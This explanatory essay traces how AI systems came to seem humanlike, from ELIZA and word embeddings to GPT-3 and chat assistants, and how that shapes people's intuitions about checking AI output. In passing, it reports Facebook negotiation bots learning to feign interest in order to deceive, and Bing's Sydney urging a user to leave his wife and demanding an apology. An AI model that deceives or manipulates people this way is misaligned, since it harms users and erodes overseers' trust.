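# How AI systems came to seem less alien, and how that changed people's sense of how to check them

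## What it means for an AI to seem alien, and what an oversight intuition is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, how the text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer questions, write code and hold conversations in ordinary prose, and people increasingly give them work that nobody will read line by line, so somebody has to decide which parts to check. Some people worry that the assistants' prose distorts this decision. Because the text reads like the work of a capable colleague, people check it as they would a colleague's, although the program behind it works quite differently. Others think the resemblance is deep enough for those habits to work well. This disagreement is hard to assess without separating the several meanings of "alien".

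### Three things that "alien" can describe

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things writers mean when they call AI alien: an unfamiliar mix of capabilities, goals that diverge from human ones, ideas that people were unlikely to think of, or internal representations that match no human concept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, titled an essay on advanced AI *An Alien Mind*, and Pierucci and colleagues take the phrase to refer mainly to the origin and capabilities of such systems. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "alienness" to mean a model's tendency to match human behaviour on the surface while operating by non-humanlike mechanisms. People who disagree about whether AI is alien may therefore only be using the word differently.

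In checking a system's work, it helps to distinguish between its output, its pattern of abilities and errors, and its internal computation. The output is the text a user reads, including its vocabulary, grammar and tone. The pattern of abilities and errors covers which tasks the system does well or badly and what its mistakes look like. The internal computation is whatever happens between the question and the answer.

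A well-known mistake shows that an AI's output can seem humanlike even when its errors and computation do not. For some years chat assistants tended to reply that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. The reply was an ordinary English sentence, but a literate adult would not make that mistake, least of all one who could also write a competent essay. The mistake came from a computation unlike reading. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a model does not receive a word as a row of letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and the model works on numbers that stand for those tokens.

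Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes examples from November 2025 in which slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, still produced wrong counts. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a social media user asked four chat assistants in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces sample replies that are friendly and well organised, with numbered reasons for leaving the car at home. Researchers describe such abilities as jagged, meaning that the system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard.

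Unfamiliar computation doesn't always lead to mistakes. Anthis and colleagues mention very small language models that use trigonometric functions to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The answers are right, and nobody could tell from them that the method was strange.

Perceived alienness is how unlike a human mind a system seems to the people who encounter it. Internal difference is how far the system's computation and pattern of abilities actually depart from a person's. Most people see only the output, so better prose can lower perceived alienness without changing internal difference.

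### How developers make a language model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how pre-training works. A language model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a computer program or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the real continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, which will continue almost any text. Given a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", it will write the Assistant's next line.

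Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers run it on many such conversations and adjust it again, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and false or harmful ones less likely. The character who gives the resulting replies is the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the model that generates it, much as a reader distinguishes a character in a novel from the novelist. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text produced while working towards an answer.

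The humanlike manner therefore comes largely from the training data. Developers do choose a name, a voice or a chat window, but they rarely program in a modern assistant's humanlike cues, which emerge from long training on human writing, as Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?*. Pre-training scores only the model's predictions, not how it computes them, so the model need not arrive at a sentence the way its human author did. But Marks and colleagues argue that predicting human writing well requires the model to represent the beliefs, intentions and desires of the people in it, which would make some of its computation rather familiar.

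### Anthropomorphism, fluency, trust and reliance

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as beliefs, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) separates three kinds of attribution: thought and understanding, feeling, and social capacities such as reciprocity. Only the first kind bears directly on whether an answer needs checking, though the others may affect how willing a person is to check. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism, which lies in how a person interprets a system, from humanlike design, which lies in how a company presents it. People can therefore anthropomorphise a system that has no name or face.

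Akbulut and colleagues explain the habit with a theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. People know more about people than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first when an unfamiliar thing somewhat resembles a person. The tendency is stronger when they want to make sense of the thing or want company. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, say the response is automatic and unconscious and occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. If so, knowing how developers build a model gives limited protection against it.

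Anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to an AI, may be accurate or at least useful for prediction. Anthropomorphic projection is a narrower term for predicting that an AI will choose or perform more like people than it does. Projection is an error by definition, and researchers can measure it.

Fluency is how smooth, grammatical and natural a text is, whether or not it is true. For example, "Strawberry contains two r's" is false, but it is as fluent as "Strawberry contains three r's."

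Trust is what people say or feel about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its output. The two can diverge, as when a clerk dislikes a program but follows it because the office requires it, or a student praises an assistant but ignores its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure both. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

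How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 95 of them right, and a user accepts them all. The user scores 95 per cent, but has accepted all five wrong answers and would have done no worse at telling right from wrong without reading any of them.

### What an oversight intuition is

Human oversight of AI means watching what a system does and stepping in to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk,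 control over their own actions (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

An overseer can have all of this and still look in the wrong place. Nobody can check everything, so people sample, and something has to guide the sampling. An oversight intuition is an unexamined expectation about what in a system needs checking, and what would reveal a fault. It determines which paragraph a reader goes back to, which figure they recalculate and when they decide that they have seen enough. Five such intuitions seem likely to carry over from dealings with people:

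- Mistakes show in the wording. A student who has not understood a topic tends to write about it vaguely or clumsily.
- Confidence goes with knowledge. Colleagues who are guessing usually hedge, or at least hesitate.
- Ability spreads across tasks as it does in a person. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can presumably add up a restaurant bill.
- A system asked why it did something reports how it did it. People expect an accountant to be able to say where a total came from.
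- Good conduct in conversation predicts good conduct at work. An employer who interviews a candidate relies on something like this.

These expectations aren't foolish, but they aren't perfectly reliable even for people, since some confident people are ignorant and some charming people are dishonest. They work tolerably well for people because the traits they connect tend to have common causes. For example, years of study improve both what someone knows and how they write about it. In a language model the causes may be different, and the connection may be as strong as in a person, weaker or absent. Experiments are needed to find out which is true, and whether people apply these expectations to AI in the first place, because a false expectation does no harm if nobody holds it.

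### The argument and what would test it

The worry about humanlike prose can now be put as an argument in four steps.

1. AI systems came to seem more human.
2. People predict and judge a humanlike system as they would a person.
3. The systems still differ from people in ways that matter for checking them.
4. So people check too little, or in the wrong places.

The claim that AI systems came to seem more human describes a change over time, so it needs evidence from more than one date. Surveys that asked similar groups the same question in different years would support it if people described AI in increasingly human terms. A decline in readers' ability to tell machine text from human text would also support it. Stable or increasingly mechanical descriptions would count against it. Vocabulary alone is weak evidence either way, because an engineer who writes that a model "knows" a fact may be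 speaking figuratively, like a driver who says the car "wants" petrol.

To test whether people judge a humanlike AI as they would a person, researchers need situations in which the AI and a person would behave differently. If both would make the same choice, a correct prediction doesn't show which of them people had in mind. The premise gains support if people's predictions of the AI are closer to human behaviour than the AI's actual behaviour is, and more support if that gap widens when the same system adopts a more humanlike manner. It loses support if people expect a cold, calculating machine, or if they learn a system's habits through use and predict them well.

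The claim that AI systems still differ from people in ways that matter says both that they differ and that the differences affect how to check them. A model that does clock arithmetic with trigonometry works differently from a person, but someone who checks its sums will catch any errors without knowing that. A difference matters for checking when knowing about it would lead someone to check different things or check more carefully. Evidence that models fail where people fail, with the same warning signs, would count against the claim even if the computation remained obscure. Some researchers also doubt that the computation is so foreign. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate on language models and linguistics, rejects the idea that models process language so differently from people that they can teach us nothing about human minds. It points to similarities between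 the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and theories of human working memory. Such similarities matter for oversight only if they extend to the kinds of mistakes models make.

Even a difference in behaviour takes some care to establish. Li and colleagues observe that a model which recommends driving to the car wash may have taken into account that the car must be there, or may simply favour driving. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash separates the two cases, since walking then makes sense. It also takes care to establish that a difference still exists, because developers retrain models constantly and the next model may not show it. But developers can also correct a well-known example without removing its cause. The strawberry question may be an example, since *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* offers evidence that recent models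 were explicitly trained on it.

The last step, the conclusion, does not follow automatically from the other three. People may misunderstand a system and still check it well, because their employer requires tests or because earlier errors have made them wary. Direct evidence of how well people check would be a record of which wrong answers they accept, and of where they look compared with where the faults are. Trust ratings cannot provide this. Checking less can also be reasonable, since checks take time and a reliable system needs fewer of them. Whether people check enough depends on how the expected harm from missed errors compares with the effort of finding them.

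Raees and Papangelis discuss automation bias, a tendency to go along with automated advice that may arise from a belief in the machine's superiority. People can hold that belief without mistaking the machine for a person, so a finding that they over-rely on chat assistants would be only weak evidence that a humanlike manner is the cause. A better test would compare two equally accurate systems, one with a humanlike manner and one without. If people accepted the same share of wrong answers from both, the humanlike manner would not explain the over-reliance.

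## How AI systems looked before chat models, from word embeddings to GPT-3

Even in the 1960s, some people who typed messages to the first chatbot could hardly believe that no person was answering. Over the following decades, AI seemed more human at some times and stranger at others, depending on which system people encountered and what they saw it do.

### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations in English (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). The program scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the most important one. One rule looked for "you" followed later by "me" and copied the words between them into the template "What makes you think I ... you". If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with "admire" or "owe money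 to" in place of "hate". When it found no keyword, it usually printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, and so supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

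Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others knew it was a program and still confided in it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence that the program kept up an illusion of understanding. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, which they don't believe understands them.

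Weizenbaum's 1966 paper opens with the idea that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains its workings in plain language. He had expected this to happen with his own program, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained it. In 1976, he wrote that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. The same article describes colleagues who welcomed the effect, including Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who believed that computer therapy would work well because patients would struggle to tell it from human therapy.

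*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, wanted to study why people mistake programs for artificial intelligences and never meant to build one. A copy by another programmer, Bernie Cosell, then spread through the early computer network ARPANET, and researchers came to know ELIZA as an AI program.

Weizenbaum also wrote in 1966 that people were basing more and more important decisions on computer output, and that whoever was responsible for a decision had to judge whether to believe the output. ELIZA made him doubt that conversation was a good basis for that judgment. He thought the test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it had heard, and that keeping a conversation going proved little. His next version of the program therefore displayed its assumptions. In one session a user typed in formulas for the areas of circles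 and spheres, gave the radius of a ball and asked for the ball's area. The program printed its assumption that a ball was a circle, with a prompt to confirm it. The user typed "no", which corrected the mistake before it produced a wrong number, and the program proposed a sphere instead.

### Arithmetic with words

Much of the AI that attracted attention in the 2010s did not converse. A word embedding, for instance, is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways of learning such vectors from a large body of text. One predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it, and the other predicts the neighbouring words from the word itself. Both methods repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the predictions, and words that appear in similar contexts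 end up with similar vectors.

A word embedding is unreadable to a person. A post in Communications of the ACM describes it as a lengthy list of numbers with no apparent connection to the properties of the thing or the word. But *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that arithmetic on these lists could be meaningful. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen".

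An invented example with two numbers per word, where real vectors have hundreds, shows the procedure. Let "man" be (1, 4), "woman" (1, 6), "king" (8, 3) and "queen" (8, 8). Then:

king − man + woman = (8, 3) − (1, 4) + (1, 6) = (8, 5)

The subtraction and addition together move "king" by the difference between "man" and "woman", which here is two steps up. No word lies exactly at (8, 5), so the program gives the nearest one as the answer.

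Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 such questions, some about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and some about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to what?). Only the exact expected word counted as correct. In one comparison, their method that did better on meaning got 55 per cent of those questions right and 59 per cent of the grammatical ones. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) goes further in interpreting such results, suggesting that simple mathematics on vectors can yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding".

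Part of the success came from a rule that the program may not return any of the words in the question. In the invented example, the word nearest to (8, 5) is "king", two steps away, while "queen" is three steps away. The program answers "queen" only because the rule excludes "king". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues mention the rule in a parenthesis. It never excluded a correct answer, since the expected answer was always a fourth word. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the rule and ran the test again. Accuracy with the standard formula fell from 74 to 21 per cent. The usual wrong answer repeated the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

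The rule also affected the vectors' apparent prejudice, another way they had seemed humanlike. Researchers and journalists often repeated the finding that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Nissim and colleagues point out that the rule prevented the software from answering "computer programmer", however unprejudiced the vectors were. When they removed the rule, the software gave that answer. They conclude only that these analogies are a poor way to measure bias, which other methods had clearly detected in word vectors.

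They also show how far an observer's expectations can shape a result. In the first version of one paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed their analogy questions. They still found examples that appeared to confirm the stereotypes they were seeking when they looked down the list of candidate answers.

Even with the question words excluded, "queen" is a good choice from up to a million remaining words, so the original result was not an illusion. But Nissim and colleagues, following earlier critics, give a duller explanation for some of the good choices, which is that "queen" may be one of the closest neighbours of "king" whatever one adds or subtracts. Neither the score nor the "queen" example could show how much the arithmetic contributed, so someone had to read the code to see which answers it ruled out.

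### Adversarial images and DeepDream

In the early 2010s, image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, seemed close to human ability judged by their test scores, but their mistakes looked very different from people's. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that researchers could change a classifier's answer almost at will by altering a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. For instance, a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may give a quite different label to an altered copy that looks the same. More surprisingly, a picture altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different photographs, so the fault was not limited to a single badly trained system.

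In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) asked what differences remained between computer and human vision now that computers could classify images nearly as well as people. They used automated searches to find images that a network scored highly for some category. Many of these images were meaningless to people, and some looked like the static on an untuned television, yet the networks labelled them as familiar objects with 99.99 per cent confidence.

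Both findings affected how researchers thought a classifier should be checked. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that a classifier with an excellent test score may not have learned the concepts that make its answers right. The fault doesn't show on the ordinary pictures in a test set, and a high confidence score doesn't rule it out. But somebody had to search for these images deliberately, so a user who submitted only ordinary photographs might never meet one. The same paper observes that much simpler classifiers than deep networks also have this weakness. Researchers still study it, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

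DeepDream, a Google program that filled photographs with eyes, dogs and pagodas, was the main way the public learned how strange image networks could be. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explain that they made the pictures by adjusting the image while keeping the network fixed, the reverse of normal training. Each adjustment strengthened whatever the network had detected in the image. If the network detected a slight resemblance to a bird in a cloud, the program made the cloud look more like a bird, which strengthened the detection, and after many rounds a detailed bird appeared.

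Birkett (2015), in *What the dog-fish and camel-bird can tell us*, repeated the common description of the results as "nightmarish", but also treated them as a clue to how human brains work. Mordvintsev and colleagues compared the process to children finding shapes in clouds. The same picture could make the network seem alien or familiar, depending on whether people looked at the dog-headed fish or thought about how the network had produced it.

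The engineers also used the pictures to inspect the networks. When they had one network turn random noise into an image of a dumbbell, every result included a muscular arm. They suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Its labels for ordinary gym photographs could all have been correct, so checking them might not have revealed the problem. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes how DeepDream grew into a small art movement while the research behind it, into how networks work, continued.

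### Comic text, a strange Go move and the Facebook bots

Text generators of the same years wrote badly enough to be funny. In a 2015 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained networks to predict text one character at a time. One trained on Shakespeare produced speeches with plausible names and line breaks but no plot, and one trained on an algebraic geometry textbook produced official-looking theorems that meant nothing. Karpathy was impressed that the networks had learned spelling and layout from single characters. In 2017 Janelle Shane, who writes the blog *AI Weirdness*, used such a network to invent names for paint colours, including "Stanky Bean" and "Turdly". Checking such text took no expertise, because both its form and its meaning broke down. Shane's readers came to see AI as an odd and rather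 dim creature, and she argued that its lack of understanding was a bigger danger than too much intelligence.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, seemed alien for the opposite reason. In March 2016 it played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, told *Wired* that it was not a human move, and called it beautiful. David Silver of DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and people who already feared that a future machine would pursue its goals in ways nobody had foreseen saw a small preview of that.

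In practice, even experts could not tell a brilliant move from a blunder by how strange it looked. The program's own estimate of its chance of winning did not always help either. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 but still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and the estimate did not collapse until around move 87. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that this was when AlphaGo had realised its mistake, then added that by "realised" he meant only the output of the network that estimates the chance of winning.

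A year later a much weaker system caused more alarm. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to divide a few books, hats and balls, which each bot valued differently. The bots first learned from negotiations between people and then practised against each other for points. Because the points depended on the deal and not on the English, some bots drifted into repetitive strings, such as "to me" many times over. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language English. In late July newspapers and websites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible. He explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI, and that bots had drifted from English in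 earlier research too.

According to the published paper, some bots whose English stayed intact learned to feign interest in an item they did not value so that they could later concede it. This deception in ordinary sentences arguably deserved more attention than the garbled English that had frightened readers, which was easy to notice and fix. Facebook also said that most of the people who negotiated with its bots did not realise they were dealing with a machine.

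### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote whole paragraphs of correct English. Its most widely shared sample continued a prompt about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 added a named expert, quotations and a theory of the animals' origin, in the style of a news report. It also called the unicorns "four-horned", which few readers seem to have noticed at first. Beside the sample, OpenAI stated that it had taken ten tries to get, and listed typical failures such as fires burning under water. OpenAI still held back the full model until November because it was worried about fake news and spam. GPT-2's errors were in the content, and a reader had to compare one sentence with another to find them, whereas Karpathy's theorems had been nonsense from the first line.

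Its much larger successor, GPT-3, appeared in 2020, and critics looked for questions that would expose a lack of understanding. The programmer Kevin Lacker asked how many eyes his foot had and how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 answered two both times. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, published similar exchanges in *The Economist* in 2022. In one, GPT-3 was asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a month and year. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

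The test with nonsense questions showed that users could not count on GPT-3 to object, and that a fluent, specific answer did not mean the question made sense. It did not show that the model could never tell sense from nonsense. GPT-3 was a base model, built to continue documents, and in a list of questions and answers every question normally gets an answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI showed that if the prompt first gave examples of nonsense questions being dismissed, GPT-3 would dismiss many of them itself.

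In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) provide the best measurement of how ordinary readers saw these models. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by people, and had GPT-2 and GPT-3 each generate 50 of each kind. They then paid 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate five texts each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Each reader saw texts by people mixed with texts by only one model.

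| Texts the readers saw | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|
| People and GPT-2 | 57.9% |
| People and GPT-3 | 49.9% |
| People and GPT-3, after a short training with examples | 55% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62 per cent with GPT-2 to 48 per cent with GPT-3. Readers of GPT-3's texts guessed "human" nearly two thirds of the time. They were almost as sure of their answers as readers of GPT-2's texts, choosing "definitely" human or "definitely" machine about half the time.

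Clark and colleagues also sorted the reasons readers gave in 150 of the responses about GPT-3. About 47 per cent of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25 per cent concerned content. The rest referred to what machines can or cannot do. One reader thought a machine would not understand a pirate's wish to be home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written the story. Another remarked that AI usually has terrible grammar. These readers expected a clumsy machine rather than a humanlike one, like the generators that had named the paint colours, so they took competent prose as evidence of a human author.

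Short training helped a little. Another 1,170 people received either written advice, three practice texts with explanations, or three pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not reliable for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The practice texts also led people to pay more attention to content, which doubled to 50 per cent of the reasons they gave.

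These were untrained people, paid about a dollar a task, who worked quickly on passages of just over a hundred words. Trained readers did better in an earlier study cited by Clark and colleagues, with a 71 per cent success rate at identifying text from a version of GPT-2. Finding mistakes in a machine's writing is also a different task from recognising it. A reader who can't tell that a machine wrote a recipe could still notice that it leaves out the flour, if asked to check it. Clark and colleagues therefore advised researchers to rely less on asking whether a text seems human, and more on whether it is useful to the person who needs it.

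## How far public and scientific descriptions of AI have become more human

The people who could not tell GPT-3's stories from human ones in 2021 were reading finished texts, and most had probably never talked with a large language model. By early 2023, more than 100 million people were using one. Researchers soon began asking the public every month what AI was like.

### LaMDA, ChatGPT and Sydney

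In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included checking whether the company's unreleased conversational model, LaMDA, produced discriminatory language, told the *Washington Post* that the model was sentient. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he based the claim on its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, and Google dismissed him in July. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2024) treats claims that LaMDA is conscious as part of a wider habit of humanlike wording in research and journalism.

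OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months people who had never followed AI were familiar with such systems. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, 30 per cent of participants knew of tools like ChatGPT in January 2023, and 73 per cent of a new sample did in April. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* compares two representative German surveys, between which the share of people who had never heard that AI can write texts fell from a third to 16 per cent.

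In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and early users found that it sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a two-hour conversation in which it told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Another user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because the year was still 2022, and when the user disagreed it asked for an apology. It sounded like a quarrelsome person, though few people would defend a mistake about the date for so long. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Sydney probably struck many people as both more human and less reliable than ChatGPT, so a system can seem more human without people thinking it needs less checking.

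### Twelve thousand metaphors

*From tools to thieves* (2025) is the best record of how opinion in general moved, which stories like these do not reveal. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month online, apart from four months when technical problems stopped them. They asked each person "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". To guard against answers written by chatbots, they disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

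One person compared AI to a professor who always has the answer, and another to a turtle trying to run like a rabbit. A program grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 kinds. Over the whole period, the most common were tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives (10 per cent), brains (10 per cent) and search engines (9 per cent). Assistants made up 8 per cent, teachers 3 per cent and friends 2 per cent.

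To measure how humanlike each metaphor was, the researchers used AnthroScore, which relies on the fact that English speakers call people "he" or "she" and things "it". Take the answer "AI is a teacher". The program hides the word "AI", leaving "___ is a teacher", and passes the sentence to RoBERTa, a language model whose training consisted of filling in such gaps. RoBERTa gives a probability for every word that might fit. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

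AnthroScore = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.40, "she" 0.30 and "it" 0.07. The two human pronouns have a combined probability of 0.70, which is 10 times that of "it", and the score is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A score of zero means that a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and a negative score means that "it" is more likely, as would be expected for "AI is a library". Cheng, Lee and colleagues counted a metaphor as humanlike if it scored above zero.

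They measured warmth and competence differently, using lists of numbers that represent whole sentences much as word embeddings represent words. For warmth, they averaged the lists for words associated with warmth, subtracted the average for words associated with coldness, and scored each metaphor by how closely its own list pointed in the resulting direction. Scores for single answers can be strange. "Shoddy thief" scored as slightly warm, and an answer about a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Such errors matter less in monthly averages if they stay about the same from month to month.

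| Measure | Change, May 2023 to August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Humanlike metaphors | +34% |
| Warmth | +41% |
| Competence | −8% |

People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a god or a robot, and less likely to compare it to a computer, a search engine, a mirror or a synthesizer (something that combines existing elements into something new). The fall in perceived competence is a little surprising, since the models improved greatly over those months. One possible reason is that more people had used a chatbot by then and seen it make mistakes.

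The sample's age, sex, ethnicity and education barely changed from month to month, so a different mix of people is unlikely to explain the trend. But the trend may be smaller than the percentages make it seem. Warmth is measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where a 41 per cent rise from a low starting point can be a small change. Around 50 people a month answered "teacher" or "friend". The study covers only the United States. It used new participants each month, so it cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

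People may also have come to mean something different by "AI". Someone who thought of search engines in 2023 and of ChatGPT in 2024 would give a more human metaphor the second time without having changed their opinion of either. AI would still have come to seem more human, because the systems people associated with the word were more humanlike, even if people were no more inclined to see a mind in the same machine.

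### Research papers and headlines

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure to study how scientists write. The paper applied it to words such as "model", "system" and "algorithm" in the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023 and some 55,000 computational linguistics papers, and in nearly 14,000 news headlines about research. Scores rose over time in both sets of abstracts, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Headlines scored higher than abstracts but showed no significant rise.

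Most scientific sentences still described the system as a thing. In a random sample, the average score was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". Some of the increase came from a change in what scientists study, as machine learning papers became a larger share of the total. Machine learning was also the only one of the ten largest fields in which human-like wording rose significantly.

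Ibrahim and Cheng extended the series to December 2024, this time counting abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above zero. Between January 2023 and December 2024, that share rose from 34 to 40 per cent across computer science, and from just over 40 to 48 per cent in papers that mentioned large language models.

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had people read the texts instead. Three students, supervised by senior academics, labelled every claim in the abstracts from one large computational linguistics conference in 2022 and in 49 news articles from mid-2023. "The model understands" counted as explicitly anthropomorphic, while "the model learnt" counted as ambiguous because a specialist reads "learnt" as a technical term and a newcomer may not.

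According to the paper's summary, 74 per cent of abstracts and 88 per cent of news articles contained some humanlike description, but the paper's own counts put the figure for abstracts at 64 per cent (386 of 603). Most of those 386 contained only ambiguous wording. Explicit wording appeared in 13 per cent of abstracts and 47 per cent of news articles, so scientists and journalists differ much more in their use of the wording most likely to mislead. Shardlow and colleagues then trained a model on these labels and ran it on almost 45,000 abstracts dating back to 1991. The predicted level of humanlike wording rose at every conference they examined.

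### Whether humanlike wording shows belief

Humanlike wording may be only a figure of speech. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" from the thought it seems to express, which the speaker may not have. All the studies of wording measure sentences, so they don't establish whether speakers have the corresponding thoughts.

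AnthroScore can give a high score to a sentence that denies any resemblance. Cheng's *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism* lists a score of 1.9 for a sentence that begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes", which means a human pronoun is nearly seven times as likely as "it". Discussions of whether someone thinks are mostly about people, and this association affects the score even when the sentence contains "don't". The scores agree only loosely with human judgment. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues found that human readers were significantly more likely to see sentences with above-average scores as anthropomorphic. But when Shardlow and colleagues compared AnthroScore with their own labels for whole abstracts, the correlation was only 0.19, with 1 being perfect agreement. AnthroScore is therefore better suited to tracking a trend over thousands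 of texts than to judging what any one author believes.

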